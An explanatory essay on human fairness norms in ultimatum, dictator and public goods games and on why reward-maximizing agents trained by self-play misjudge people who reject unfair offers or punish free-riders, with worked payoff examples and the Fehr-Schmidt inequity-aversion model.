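# Human fairness norms and costly punishment as a test for agents trained to maximize reward

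## The games, the agents and the gap between them

People have norms about how to divide gains and share burdens, and many will pay to uphold them. In experiments with real money, they reject offers they consider unfair, even though accepting would leave them richer, and they spend their own earnings to reduce the earnings of people who benefit from a group's efforts without contributing. Economists and psychologists study this behaviour with a few simple games, which can also be used to test artificial agents. An agent trained only to raise its own score, among partners trained the same way, may never have encountered this behaviour and so may not expect it.

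Suppose an agent proposes how to split $10 with a partner, who can accept or refuse. If the partner refuses, both get nothing. In training, every partner accepted whatever the agent offered, because a dollar is more than nothing, so the agent learned to offer $1 and keep $9. When the agent then offers $1 to a person, the person refuses and both get nothing.

In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated proposer and responder together, rewarding each only with the money it received. The proposer learned to offer an unfair split, and the responder learned to accept any split. When the researchers substituted a responder that refused very low offers, as people do, the two settled on $8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder. Those refusals came from GPT-4, a language model told to impersonate a human, so the simulation is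 evidence about how a proposer adapts to refusals but only weak evidence about which offers real people refuse.

### The ultimatum, dictator and public goods games

The game in this example is the ultimatum game. Werner Güth began preparing the first experiment on it in 1977. Güth and Kocher (2013) set out its rules formally in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*. A proposer suggests how to split a fixed sum into x for herself and y for the responder. If the responder accepts, each receives the suggested amount, and if the responder rejects, both receive zero.

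A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer y. A proposer who knows this offers the smallest possible unit. This reasoning is called backward induction, which means working out the last move first and then the best move before it, given what will follow.

Game theory does not quite force that answer, though. Suppose the responder has a fixed policy of rejecting anything below half, and the proposer knows it. The proposer's best move is then to offer half, and the responder's is to accept it. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. The same construction supports every possible split. The generous splits are ruled out only if we also require that the responder would still want to reject a low offer after receiving it, which a responder who maximizes money would not.

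Many people reject low offers. In Güth and Kocher's summary, proposers offer around 40 to 50 percent on average, such offers almost always succeed, and acceptance rates fall quickly towards zero for offers below 20 percent. A rejection curve shows this pattern by giving the probability of rejection for each size of offer. Given the observed rejection rates, a proposer earns most by offering between 40 and 50 percent. Some human proposers reason by backward induction, which is the same mistake the agent in the example makes, and they fail to reach a deal more often than not.

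The dictator game removes the responder's right to refuse. *Dictator game giving*, by Bolton, Katok and Zwick, describes a game in which one player divides a fixed sum between herself and a recipient. A dictator who cares only about money gives nothing. The game is useful mainly when compared with the ultimatum game, because fear of rejection may explain a proposer's generosity but cannot explain a dictator's.

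Larger groups need a different game. In the public goods game each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The pot pays every member the same amount, whether or not that member put anything in. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used groups of four with 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. The payoff is then:

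payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions)

A player who puts in one token gets 0.4 back, a net loss of 0.6, while the group gets 1.6 tokens in total. This conflict between individual and group interests exists in any version of the game where each token contributed returns less than one token to the contributor and more than one to the group.

With these numbers, four players who keep everything end with 20 each, and four who contribute everything end with 32 each. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three get 24 each and the fourth, whom economists call a free-rider, gets 44. Each player earns more by contributing less, whatever the others do.

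Some versions add a punishment stage. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), players see what each of the others contributed and may then assign each of them up to ten points. A point costs the player who assigns it one token and takes three from the player who receives it. The free-rider with 44 tokens has 12 more than full cooperation would have paid, so four points cancel the advantage and a fifth makes free-riding worse than cooperating. If one contributor assigns all four points, she drops from 24 tokens to 20.

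The price of punishment varies between experiments. In Fehr and Gächter's earlier design, each point took a tenth of the target's first-stage income, and the cost to the punisher rose from one token for a single point to 30 for ten. Results from the two designs are therefore not comparable point for point.

Players who care only about money, and who know this of each other, should never punish. In the last round, punishing costs money and brings nothing back, so nobody does it. The threat of punishment is therefore empty, and nobody contributes. The same reasoning applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. Real people who stay in the same group, however, might punish because they hope to profit from better behaviour later. To rule out this motive, Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups every round in some sessions, and in one variant they made sure that no two people ever met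 twice.

### Costly punishment and inequity aversion

Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce someone else's. Assigning punishment points in the public goods game is the obvious example, but rejecting an ultimatum offer also qualifies. Rejecting $1 out of $10 costs the responder $1 and the proposer $9, while rejecting $4 costs them $4 and $6. As offers improve, then, punishment costs the responder more and the proposer less, while the grievance behind it presumably shrinks.

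Besides punishing free-riders, players sometimes pay to punish people who contributed at least as much as they did. Herrmann and colleagues call this second kind antisocial punishment, and they found it in many of the 16 places where they ran the game. The definition depends only on the contributions, so it covers punishment for any reason, including revenge and spite.

One explanation for why people pay to punish is that they have social preferences, meaning stable motives that give weight to other people's payoffs or conduct. The best-known candidate is inequity aversion, a preference against unequal payoffs, which Fehr and Schmidt (1999) expressed as a formula in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. Inequality is disadvantageous to a player who has less than others and advantageous to a player who has more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people may dislike both kinds, but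 dislike the disadvantageous kind at least as much as the advantageous kind.

Rejecting $1 out of $10 makes sense on this account because both players then get nothing, instead of $1 and $9. So does punishing the free-rider, who has 44 tokens against the punisher's 24. Antisocial punishment is harder to explain. Everyone draws the same amount from the pot, so a player who put in more than the punisher has fewer tokens left, and paying one token to take three from that player widens the gap. Based on the payoffs of a single round, a dislike of inequality between the two gives no reason for the act, and an agent designed around that dislike would have no obvious reason to expect it.

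### Reward maximization, self-play and best responses

A reward-maximizing agent is a program whose training strengthens any behavior that raises its own score, or reward, with no weight on what others receive. The designer chooses how to calculate the reward. If it equals the dollars the agent receives, rejecting a $1 offer scores zero and accepting it scores one, so training makes rejection rarer. A designer can also subtract something from the reward when payoffs are unequal, which produces a different agent with a built-in form of inequity aversion.

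Agents need partners to train with, and copies of themselves are the easiest to supply. This method, called self-play, starts either from nothing or from a model of human play. It has an excellent record in chess, Go and poker, but Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* why that record does not carry over to games with room for cooperation. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, sound self-play methods converge on a strategy that, if the game is balanced, does not lose on average against any opponent. Games that allow cooperation offer no such guarantee, even with unlimited computing power.

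*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small game trees to show what happens when an agent misjudges a human. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent expects the human to help reach the best outcome, worth 8 points, but the human chooses differently and both get 1. Misjudging a rival can therefore be harmless or even helpful to the agent, while misjudging a partner hurts them both. The ultimatum game is neither purely competitive nor purely cooperative, but a proposer who misjudges the responder is also at risk, because the responder can reject the offer and leave both with nothing.

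The agent needs a best response to people, which is the action that earns the most given how they actually behave. Suppose people accept $1 out of $10 one time in ten and accept $4 nearly every time. An offer of $1 then earns the proposer 90 cents on average, and an offer of $4 earns close to $6. In the same game, the $1 offer was a best response to copies of the agent that accept everything.

To find the better offer, the agent needs a human partner model, which predicts how people will act so the agent can choose its own actions. The simplest way to get one is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to copy recorded human choices. Carroll and colleagues built such a model from recordings of people playing together, then trained an agent to do well alongside it.

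Reward maximizers sometimes learn to split evenly. In *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), two simple learning programs played the ultimatum game repeatedly, each basing its move on the previous round. When the programs retained old experience and gave future rewards a high weight, they mostly settled on even splits. Rejecting a low offer can increase a program's total reward if it leads to a better offer later. Programs that quickly discarded old experience or gave future rewards little weight mostly settled on low offers.

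A reward-maximizing agent can therefore reject an offer when doing so increases its later reward. But it has no reason to reject a stranger's only offer, or to punish someone in the last round. An agent trained only on those cases is least likely to learn anything like human behaviour.

### The generalization gap

The generalization gap is the loss in performance when an agent trained with one kind of partner meets another. In the illustration above, the agent earned $9 a round with its copies and earns 90 cents with people, a gap of $8.10. Even the best available strategy earns only about $6 a round with these people, so about $3 of the gap comes from people being harder to exploit than the copies, not from bad training. The remaining $5.10 or so comes from the agent making the wrong offer.

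Carroll and colleagues made much the same distinction in a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup together. For comparison, they trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the model of human play that they used for testing. When partnered with that model, it scored far higher than self-play agents did, but lower than self-play agents scored with copies of themselves. The first difference is the part of the self-play agents' loss that better training could recover.

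Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, still describe self-play agents as prone to fail with new partners, because the agents settle on habits that work only with copies of themselves. The researchers trained an agent with varied partners across many kitchens, and it outscored the other methods they tried in a test with 73 people.

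The cooks in *Overcooked* share one reward. Both players want the soup served, so when the team fails, the cause is a clash of habits or a lack of skill. In the ultimatum game, a person who rejects $1 understands the offer and turns down the money anyway. Training an agent with more varied partners prepares it for such rejections only if some of those partners turn down money. A set of partners can vary in habits and skill without including anyone who does, because they may all be maximizing their own income.

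Whether an agent has closed the gap is really three questions, and success on one does not guarantee success on the others.

**Does the agent predict what people do?** The relevant evidence compares an agent's forecasts with decisions by people whose choices were not in its training data. Predicting who punishes whom, and how heavily, is harder than predicting the rejection curve. Antisocial punishment is harder still to predict, because a model that has learned only that people like equal splits will miss it. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) points out that AI systems now work as negotiation bots and hiring algorithms, and that people may cooperate less with a machine than with a person. Even an accurate rejection curve measured between humans could therefore lead an agent to misjudge how often people will reject its own offers.

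**Does it act well on the prediction?** The evidence is how well the agent does when it plays with people. An agent can predict people well but play badly with them, or the reverse. Carroll and colleagues' model of human play predicted real people much less well than simulated ones, yet agents trained with it generally still did better with real people than self-play agents did. But a planning program with an inaccurate human model could do much worse than one with the correct model, because it got stuck.

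How well an agent plays also depends on the standard used to judge it, and the best agent by one standard may not be the best by another. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a bargaining experiment with 129 people that used agents selected by different standards. Two were chosen for their own earnings, one for the total earned by both sides and one for the smallest inequality. The experiment also included an agent trained by plain self-play.

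**Does it share the motive?** An agent shares the motive if its choices give stable weight to what others receive or how they behave, including when this lowers its own payoff. It need not have feelings. A generous offer is weak evidence of this motive because, as Güth and Kocher note, human proposers may offer a large share either because they expect a smaller one to be rejected or because they care about fairness. The same ambiguity applies to an agent that offers half.

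Comparing an agent's offers in the ultimatum game and the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject, helps to show whether it is being fair or avoiding rejection. *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994) found that people playing for money behaved significantly differently in the two games, and concluded that fairness alone could not explain the offers. An agent that offers $4 in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game has probably learned little beyond how to avoid rejection. An agent's behaviour as responder is also informative, at least in a single anonymous round, where rejecting an offer can never raise its own earnings. However, an agent trained by behavioural cloning on human responders will reject low offers simply because the recorded people did. To tell copying from a stable preference, researchers have to change the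 game in ways the recordings do not cover and see whether the agent's rejections still depend on how unfair the offer is.

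## What agents learn when every partner maximizes reward

Training strengthens whatever behavior happened to earn reward, so an agent that trains only with other reward maximizers can end up playing in any of several quite different ways. The standard prediction is that it should learn to offer as little as possible and accept any offer, but that prediction comes from backward induction, which training does not perform.

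### Every split is an equilibrium

When players divide 10 in whole units and the minimum offer is 1, the responder always gets more by accepting than by rejecting. By backward induction, the responder would accept any offer, so the proposer offers 1.

Game theorists call this pair of strategies subgame-perfect because each player's plan remains the best one at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. The minimum offer of 1 keeps the answer unique. A responder who receives 0 loses nothing by refusing, and Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) note in *Learning To Be Imperfect* that this indifference creates a few more subgame-perfect outcomes, though none gives the responder more than one cent of a dollar.

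Nash equilibrium is a weaker condition than subgame perfection, and every split can satisfy it. Gale and colleagues use a pie of 40 and describe the responder's plan by a single number, the lowest offer she will accept. Whenever the proposer offers exactly that number, neither player gains by changing plans alone. The game therefore has forty Nash equilibria, one for each offer from 1 to 40, and only the one at 1 is subgame-perfect.

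The equilibrium at 20, for example, fails the stricter test because the responder plans to refuse an offer of 5, even though refusing would lose her 5. *Ultimatum game* (2023) calls such a refusal a non-credible threat. Credibility matters to a player who reasons about the threat, but much less to a program that learns from reward. If the program never receives an offer of 5, it never loses reward by planning to refuse one, so training doesn't weaken the plan. Low offers made by accident or during exploration do push the responder toward accepting, but whether that is enough to change its plan depends on the details of learning. In simulations by Gale and colleagues, the usual offer ended anywhere from 1 to 9 out of 40.

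Self-play can even move agents away from the subgame-perfect offer. In *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agents began by making low offers to each other and shifted over time towards fair ones, which their partners were more likely to accept. So knowing that an agent was trained among reward maximizers is not enough to predict what it will offer.

### Where the self-play guarantee stops

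Chess and poker programs escape this problem because of a theorem about two-player zero-sum games, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, state as follows. Let A be the table of payoffs to one player, x that player's strategy and y the opponent's, where a strategy may mix several actions at random. Then:

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy) = V

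The left side is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent. The right side is the lowest average payoff to which an opponent can hold that player. Both sides equal V, so the player has a strategy that earns at least V on average against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, V is zero, and the strategy is to play each action with probability 1/3.

This is why training against copies works there. An agent that has found such a strategy doesn't need a model of its opponent, even if the opponent learned the game somewhere else. But it can miss chances to win. Against a person who always plays rock, the agent breaks even, although playing paper would win every round.

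People often overlook that the convergence guarantee applies to the average of the strategies played during training, and that the final version of the agent may not converge. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that simple self-play can circle around the equilibrium without ever settling on it.

An ultimatum proposer can plan for the worst in the same way. The worst possible responder rejects everything, so every offer earns the proposer zero, and worst-case planning gives it no reason to prefer one offer to another. To do better, the proposer has to guess how the responder will behave, and in self-play it guesses that the responder is a copy of itself.

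Players also can't mix strategies from different equilibria, as they can in a zero-sum game. One training run might end with agents that offer 1 and accept 1, and another with agents that offer 5 and insist on 5. Both runs have converged, and each kind of agent does well with its training partners. But when a low-offer agent proposes to an even-split agent, both get nothing. Garrido-Merchán concludes more generally that an agent's score with its training partners measures the pair, not the agent. He recommends scoring agents against those from separate runs (cross-play) and against partners held out of training.

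Agents may also fail to reach an equilibrium at all. Garrido-Merchán reviews a proof that no fixed learning rule can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game if it has no memory or randomness and ignores the other players' payoffs. Some rules that add memory and randomness do better. For the ultimatum game, though, this seems a smaller worry than the possibility that agents quickly converge on an equilibrium that people do not play.

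*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) explains that once agents converge in a cooperative game, neither partner gains by trying something else alone, so self-play stops producing varied experience. Nothing in the game favors the human way of playing. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of agents that invent a means of communication with their copies, which will almost certainly not be English. The same problem arises without language. DORA, an agent for the board game *Diplomacy*, was superhuman in a two-player version but weak in the full seven-player game unless its partners were copies of itself. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe how training penalized Cicero, a later agent that negotiates in English, for straying too far from human play.

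The guarantee can fail with three players, even when the total payoff is fixed. Hughes and colleagues study a game in which three players each choose one of two actions, and a player whose choice differs from the other two loses. One player always chooses the same action. The other two are learning agents, which could both choose the opposite action and get half the prize each. Unless they started out doing so, they learned to copy the first player and got a third each.

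### What a wrong guess about the responder costs

The table gives a numerical example of the ultimatum proposer's problem. The pie is again 10, and the acceptance rates are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance that a person accepts | Expected earnings with people | Earnings with copies that accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.40 | 3.2 | 8 |
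| 3 | 7 | 0.70 | 4.9 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.95 | 5.7 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5 |

Each figure for people is the amount the proposer keeps multiplied by the chance that the offer is accepted. An agent that learned by playing copies of itself that accept every offer will offer a person 1 and earn 0.9 on average. A selfish agent that knows how often people reject each offer will offer 4 and earn 5.7 on average. The person's expected payoff also rises, from 0.1 to 3.8, although the agent gives no weight to it.

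The selfish agent stops at 4 because offering one more unit would lower its expected reward. Raising the offer from 3 to 4 reduces what the proposer keeps by a seventh but raises acceptance by more than a third. Raising it from 4 to 5 reduces what the proposer keeps by a sixth and raises acceptance by only about a twentieth. If fewer than five in six people accepted an offer of 4, the same agent would offer half.

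Human proposers seem to make a similar calculation. *Isomorphic Strategy Spaces in Game Theory* (2013) cites evidence that they adjust their offers to the chances of acceptance to earn more, even though they don't reach the subgame-perfect solution.

The best offer also depends on which group's acceptance curve the agent faces. Suppose a different group always accepts 5, accepts 4 half the time, accepts 3 one time in ten, and accepts nothing lower. Offering this group 4 earns the agent 3 on average, while offering 5 earns it 5. If the agent cannot tell which of the two groups it is facing and thinks them equally likely, an offer of 4 is worth 4.35 on average and an offer of 5 is worth 5, so uncertainty alone leads a purely selfish agent to split the pie evenly.

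### Conventions and motives

An agent can misjudge people in two ways that produce similar scores. It may have settled on a different convention from theirs, or it may be wrong about what they want.

Carroll and colleagues give an example of clashing conventions from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Agents that trained together came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. No person would guess this code, but a person who learned it would happily use it, since both players want the same result. Zhang and colleagues found similar habits in a task where two agents must meet at one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained with copies of themselves across many layouts handled new goal locations well, but when paired with an unfamiliar partner in an unfamiliar layout, they scored only about half as much as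 agents trained with a varied population.

People who refuse a $1 offer do so deliberately, and training with varied partners prepares an agent for this only if some of those partners also turn down money. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a common method, fictitious co-play, in which the partners are fully trained self-play agents and earlier versions of those agents. These partners differ in habits and skill, but they all learned from the same reward.

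Economists disagree about how far fairness is a convention. Binmore and Swierzbinski (2006), in *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way*, treat it as largely one. On their account, the framing of a laboratory experiment triggers a social norm that people bring from everyday life, where it evolved to select one equilibrium in repeated dealings. Since any split is an equilibrium for players who maximize income, the norm can persist without any strong taste for fairness. Experience might eventually erode it, but slowly. In one of their simulations of a $40 pie, play stayed near a split of $7 for the proposer and $33 for the responder for about 5,000 periods, whereas laboratory experiments commonly allow about ten.

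This explains fairly well why low offers are rare, but it explains less well why responders refuse the low offers that people do make. A responder offered $1 gives up money by refusing it, even if her plan to refuse was part of an equilibrium. Binmore and Swierzbinski can reply that she is following a habit that serves her well elsewhere and has not yet learned that it fails here. Experiments could in principle distinguish such a habit from a motive to refuse, since only the habit should fade with enough experience.

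The difference matters less at first than later to an agent predicting her, because she refuses today either way. But an agent that relies on a convention should expect her refusals to change with the framing and with practice.

Even a weak motive can have large effects. Binmore and Swierzbinski show this for public goods games with punishment. Suppose everyone slightly enjoys punishing bad behaviour, and all punish only the worst free-rider. They share the cost, so each pays next to nothing. Nobody wants to be the worst free-rider, so full contribution is an equilibrium. An agent that assumes people have no such motive will predict that nobody contributes, even though its assumption about each person is only slightly wrong.

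### When fairness standards collide

Two agents can each have a sense of fairness and still fail to cooperate. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study what they call bargaining problems, which are games with several efficient equilibria where the players prefer different ones. An equilibrium is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse.

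Stastny and colleagues use the term normative disagreement for failures to cooperate that arise when agents follow different standards of fairness or welfare. Their simplest example is a lopsided version of a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two players want to attend the same concert, and they get nothing if they go to different ones. Suppose, for illustration, that Bach gives them 4 and 1, while Stravinsky gives them 2 each. Bach has the larger total, 5 against 4, but Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, who gets 2 instead of 1. Tossing a coin that both can see is also defensible, because it maximizes the product of their expected payoffs. If one agent maximizes the total and the other protects the worse-off player, they go to different concerts and both get zero.

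In one study, researchers trained agents separately and then paired them. In the prisoner's dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate runs typically cooperated. In asymmetric games, performance fell mildly when the two agents had the same standard of fairness and sharply when they had different ones. One of the standards was inequality aversion, so building that into an agent does not protect it when its partner has a different standard.

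Some agents also treated partners who followed a different standard as cheaters. In one game, two players moved around a grid collecting coins, some of which they could only take together. Taking only the shared coins gave the highest total but favoured one player, so a standard that counts inequality lets the other player take a coin alone now and then. An agent trained for the highest total treated some of these moves as defection and punished them.

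Stastny and colleagues addressed this by giving each agent a set of acceptable standards instead of a single one. When an agent noticed that its partner was following a different standard, it drew again from its set. Coordination then failed only when the two sets did not overlap. But an agent willing to accept either standard ends up following whichever one its partner insists on, which benefits the partner. These agents also knew each other's rewards exactly, whereas an agent dealing with a person does not know that person's rewards exactly.

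### Is the reward to blame, or the partners?

The $1 offer could result from the agent's reward, which counts only its own score, or from its training with partners who accept anything. Self-play makes these causes hard to separate because the partners are copies of the agent with the same reward function.

One way to separate them is to keep the reward and change the partners. In the table, the same selfish calculation gives an offer of 1 with copies and 4 with people. In *Overcooked*, Carroll and colleagues kept the learning algorithm and the reward but replaced the copy with their model of human play, and the resulting agents generally worked better with people. The players in that game share a reward, so the result isn't direct evidence about fairness. A more relevant example is Coletta and colleagues' simulated proposer, which moved to an $8 and $2 split when they gave it a responder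 that refused low offers. In Garrido-Merchán's theoretical account, an agent whose partners' behaviour is fixed and known faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and maximizing reward is the right way to solve it.

Even a small chance of meeting a partner who reciprocates may be enough to make income maximizers cooperate. Binmore and Swierzbinski describe a labour market in which employers post high or low wages and well-paid workers choose whether to make an effort. If everyone maximizes income over a known number of periods, employers always pay low wages. But suppose each player has a small chance of being a "reciprocating robot", which pays well and works hard until it sees anyone do otherwise. With enough periods, there are then equilibria in which everybody cooperates until near the end, because the income maximizers profit by imitating the robots.

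Reward maximizers do not always learn to make low offers when they play each other. The programs in Zheng and colleagues' experiments often settled on even splits when they played each other repeatedly, and *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports similar findings for larger populations.

All of this concerns the agent as proposer. As responder in a single anonymous round, the agent never gains by refusing an offer, whoever it trains with, so the reward itself makes it accept low offers. In self-play, the proposer learns only from this responder, which is how a selfish reward leads it to make bad offers to people.

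Building a dislike of inequality into the reward also changes the copies, so the proposer now encounters refusals, but the designer determines which offers the copies refuse. If they refuse everything below 3, a proposer that cares mainly about its own earnings learns to offer 3 and earns 4.9 with the people in the table. If they refuse everything below 5, it offers 5 and earns 5. Both are far better than 0.9. To reach 5.7 with any confidence, the designer would need to know how often real people refuse each offer.

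## Laboratory experiments on rejected offers and the inequity-aversion model

Researchers can measure how often real people refuse each offer. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) first tried this in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, with 21 pairs of players who had never seen the game, each pair dividing between 4 and 10 German marks. According to Falk, in *Bargaining experiments*, proposers offered 37 percent on average, and the most common offer was half, made by seven of the 21. When the players, now more experienced, played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

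### What proposers offer and responders refuse

An experiment with 21 games a week is too small to show how the rejection rate changes with the size of the offer. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 sets of results from 37 papers, excluding experiments with hypothetical money. The typical sum to be divided was $10. Proposers offered 40.4 percent on average, and responders rejected 16.2 percent of offers. The rejection rate varied much more between experiments than the average offer did, and some of that variation was regional.

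The 16 percent refusal rate covers only the offers people chose to make, and few people make low ones. Fehr and Schmidt pooled nine sets of results, in which 71 percent of offers gave the responder between 40 and 50 percent, and fewer than 4 percent gave less than 20 percent. An agent that offers 10 percent should therefore expect a refusal rate far above 16 percent. *Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis of ultimatum and dictator games, also puts the average offer at 40 percent and notes that most responders refuse offers of 20 percent or less.

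Responders' decisions depend on how the experiment is designed. In some experiments the responder sees an offer and accepts or refuses it. In others she states the lowest offer she would accept before seeing one, which economists call the strategy method. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that refusal rates were about 13 percentage points higher under the strategy method, for the same average offer. People seem to be stricter about hypothetical offers than about actual ones. Across 33 studies of games in which two people share a loss, responders also demand significantly more than they do when sharing a gain. Anyone who trains an agent on recorded refusals therefore needs to know how the experimenters collected them.

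Some economists doubted at first that the result would survive in a slightly richer game. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1985) let a responder who refused an offer make a counteroffer, but the amount to be divided then fell from 100 pence to 25. A first player who cares only about money, and expects the same of his partner, offers about 25 pence. In the first game the most common offer was 50. When the responders then played as proposers, their most common offer was 25, as the theory predicts. But Falk points out that the instructions told players they would be doing the researchers a favour by maximizing their winnings. A split of 75 to 25 is also much easier to accept than one of 99 to 1.

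Güth and Tietz tested that second explanation by choosing pies that shrank to a tenth or to nine tenths of their size, so theory predicted offers of about 10 percent in the first game and 90 percent in the second. First players offered 24 and 30 percent on average. After the players swapped roles, the average offers were 33 and 41 percent, further from the prediction in the first game and still far below it in the second.

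Ochs and Roth (1989) recorded 760 of these longer games, in which a refusal led to a counteroffer. Responders refused 16 percent of first offers, and in 81 percent of those cases they then asked for less money than they had turned down, giving up money for a more equal share of a smaller total.

### Raising the stakes

Refusing $2 costs a responder little, so experimenters have tested whether fairness still matters when more money is at stake. Early evidence suggested that it does. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1996) compared sums of $10 and $100 and found no significant difference, and some of their players turned down as much as $30. Lisa Cameron's *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* tested higher stakes in Indonesia, where research money buys more. The largest sum was three times what the average participant spent in a month. Responders became more willing to accept a given percentage,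 but proposers hardly changed their offers. They may have been cautious because a refusal would now cost them months of spending.

In those experiments, proposers rarely made low offers, especially with large sums, so the researchers could say little about how people respond to low offers at high stakes. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) addressed this by nudging proposers in Indian villages towards unequal offers. They varied the sum being divided by a factor of a thousand, up to roughly a year's income. Responders were less likely to refuse the same percentage offer as the stakes rose, and at the highest stakes only one of 24 refused.

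Both sets of results can be right. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimated that making the pie 48 percent larger reduces refusals about as much as raising the offer by one percentage point of the pie. By that measure, going from $10 to $100 has the same effect as raising the offer by around six percentage points, which a small experiment could easily miss. The effect of making the pie a thousand times larger would be much harder to miss. An agent that aimed only to earn the most, and learned its rejection curve from $10 games, would therefore offer too much in a deal worth a year's wages.

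### Generosity and the fear of refusal

Forsythe and colleagues compared the ultimatum and dictator games and showed how much of proposers' generosity depends on the responder's right to refuse. In their ultimatum games, for $5 and $10, 82 percent of offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the money, and none was below 20 percent. When the responder lost the right to refuse and the money was real, the most common offer dropped to zero, though a second cluster of dictators still gave about half. When the money was imaginary, offers were much the same in both games, so people asked to guess their own behaviour would have overstated their generosity.

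Dictators may give more when they know the experimenter can see their choices. Hoffman and colleagues ran a dictator game in which players knew the researchers could not trace anyone's choice. About 70 percent of dictators gave nothing, and almost nobody gave more than 30 percent of the money.

Bolton and Zwick (1995) tested whether proposers make good offers because they fear refusal or because they fear the experimenter's disapproval. They used an impunity game, in which a responder who refuses forfeits her own share but the proposer keeps his. If proposers make good offers because refusal would cost them money, their offers should fall sharply in this game, and they did. In the last five rounds, every proposer made the offer that a money-maximizer would make. By contrast, hiding choices from the researchers made little difference to offers in the ordinary ultimatum game.

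So most of the generosity in ultimatum offers is strategic, and the refusals are the part that needs another explanation.

### The Fehr-Schmidt utility function

Fehr and Schmidt kept the assumption that players reason well and changed what they want. With two players, i and j, who receive xᵢ and xⱼ, player i's utility is:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The first term is i's own money. Alpha is the weight on each dollar by which i is behind, and beta the weight on each dollar by which i is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that beta is at least zero, less than one, and no larger than alpha. Someone with a beta of one would throw away a dollar to reduce her lead by a dollar, which seems implausible. Alpha has no upper limit. In larger groups, each player compares herself with every other player and averages the differences, but she does not care how the others compare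 among themselves.

Suppose a responder with an alpha of 0.5 receives an offer of $2 out of $10. Accepting puts her $6 behind, so her utility is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Refusing leaves both players with nothing and gives her a utility of zero, so she refuses.

To find her threshold in general, let the pie be 1 and the offer s, with s below one half. If she accepts, she is behind by (1 − s) − s, or 1 − 2s. She accepts when:

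s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0

which rearranges to:

s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

| Alpha | Lowest acceptable share | Lowest acceptable offer out of $10 | Loss to the proposer that makes giving up $1 worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 | No loss is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | $2.50 | $3.00 |
| 1 | 0.33 | $3.33 | $2.00 |
| 4 | 0.44 | $4.44 | $1.25 |

The lowest offer a responder will accept rises quickly with alpha at first, then levels off. An alpha of one third is enough to make a responder refuse anything below 20 percent, and no alpha is large enough to make one refuse half. Responders also accept any offer above half, because with beta below one the money gained by accepting always outweighs the discomfort of being ahead.

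Now take the proposer, who is ahead whenever he offers less than half. If the responder accepts, his utility is:

(1 − s) − β(1 − 2s)

When the proposer gives away one more cent, he loses a cent and the responder gains one, so the gap between them narrows by two cents. The narrower gap is worth 2β cents to him. He therefore wants to keep giving, up to an equal split, only if β exceeds 0.5. At exactly 0.5 he is indifferent, and below it he wants to offer as little as the responder will accept.

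The model predicts that in the dictator game, where nobody can refuse an offer, people with a beta above 0.5 give half and everyone else gives nothing. Forsythe and colleagues found clusters of dictators at these two amounts, which fits the prediction well. It doesn't explain the dictators who give something in between, and Fehr and Schmidt concede that some people's dislike of being ahead must grow more than proportionally with the gap.

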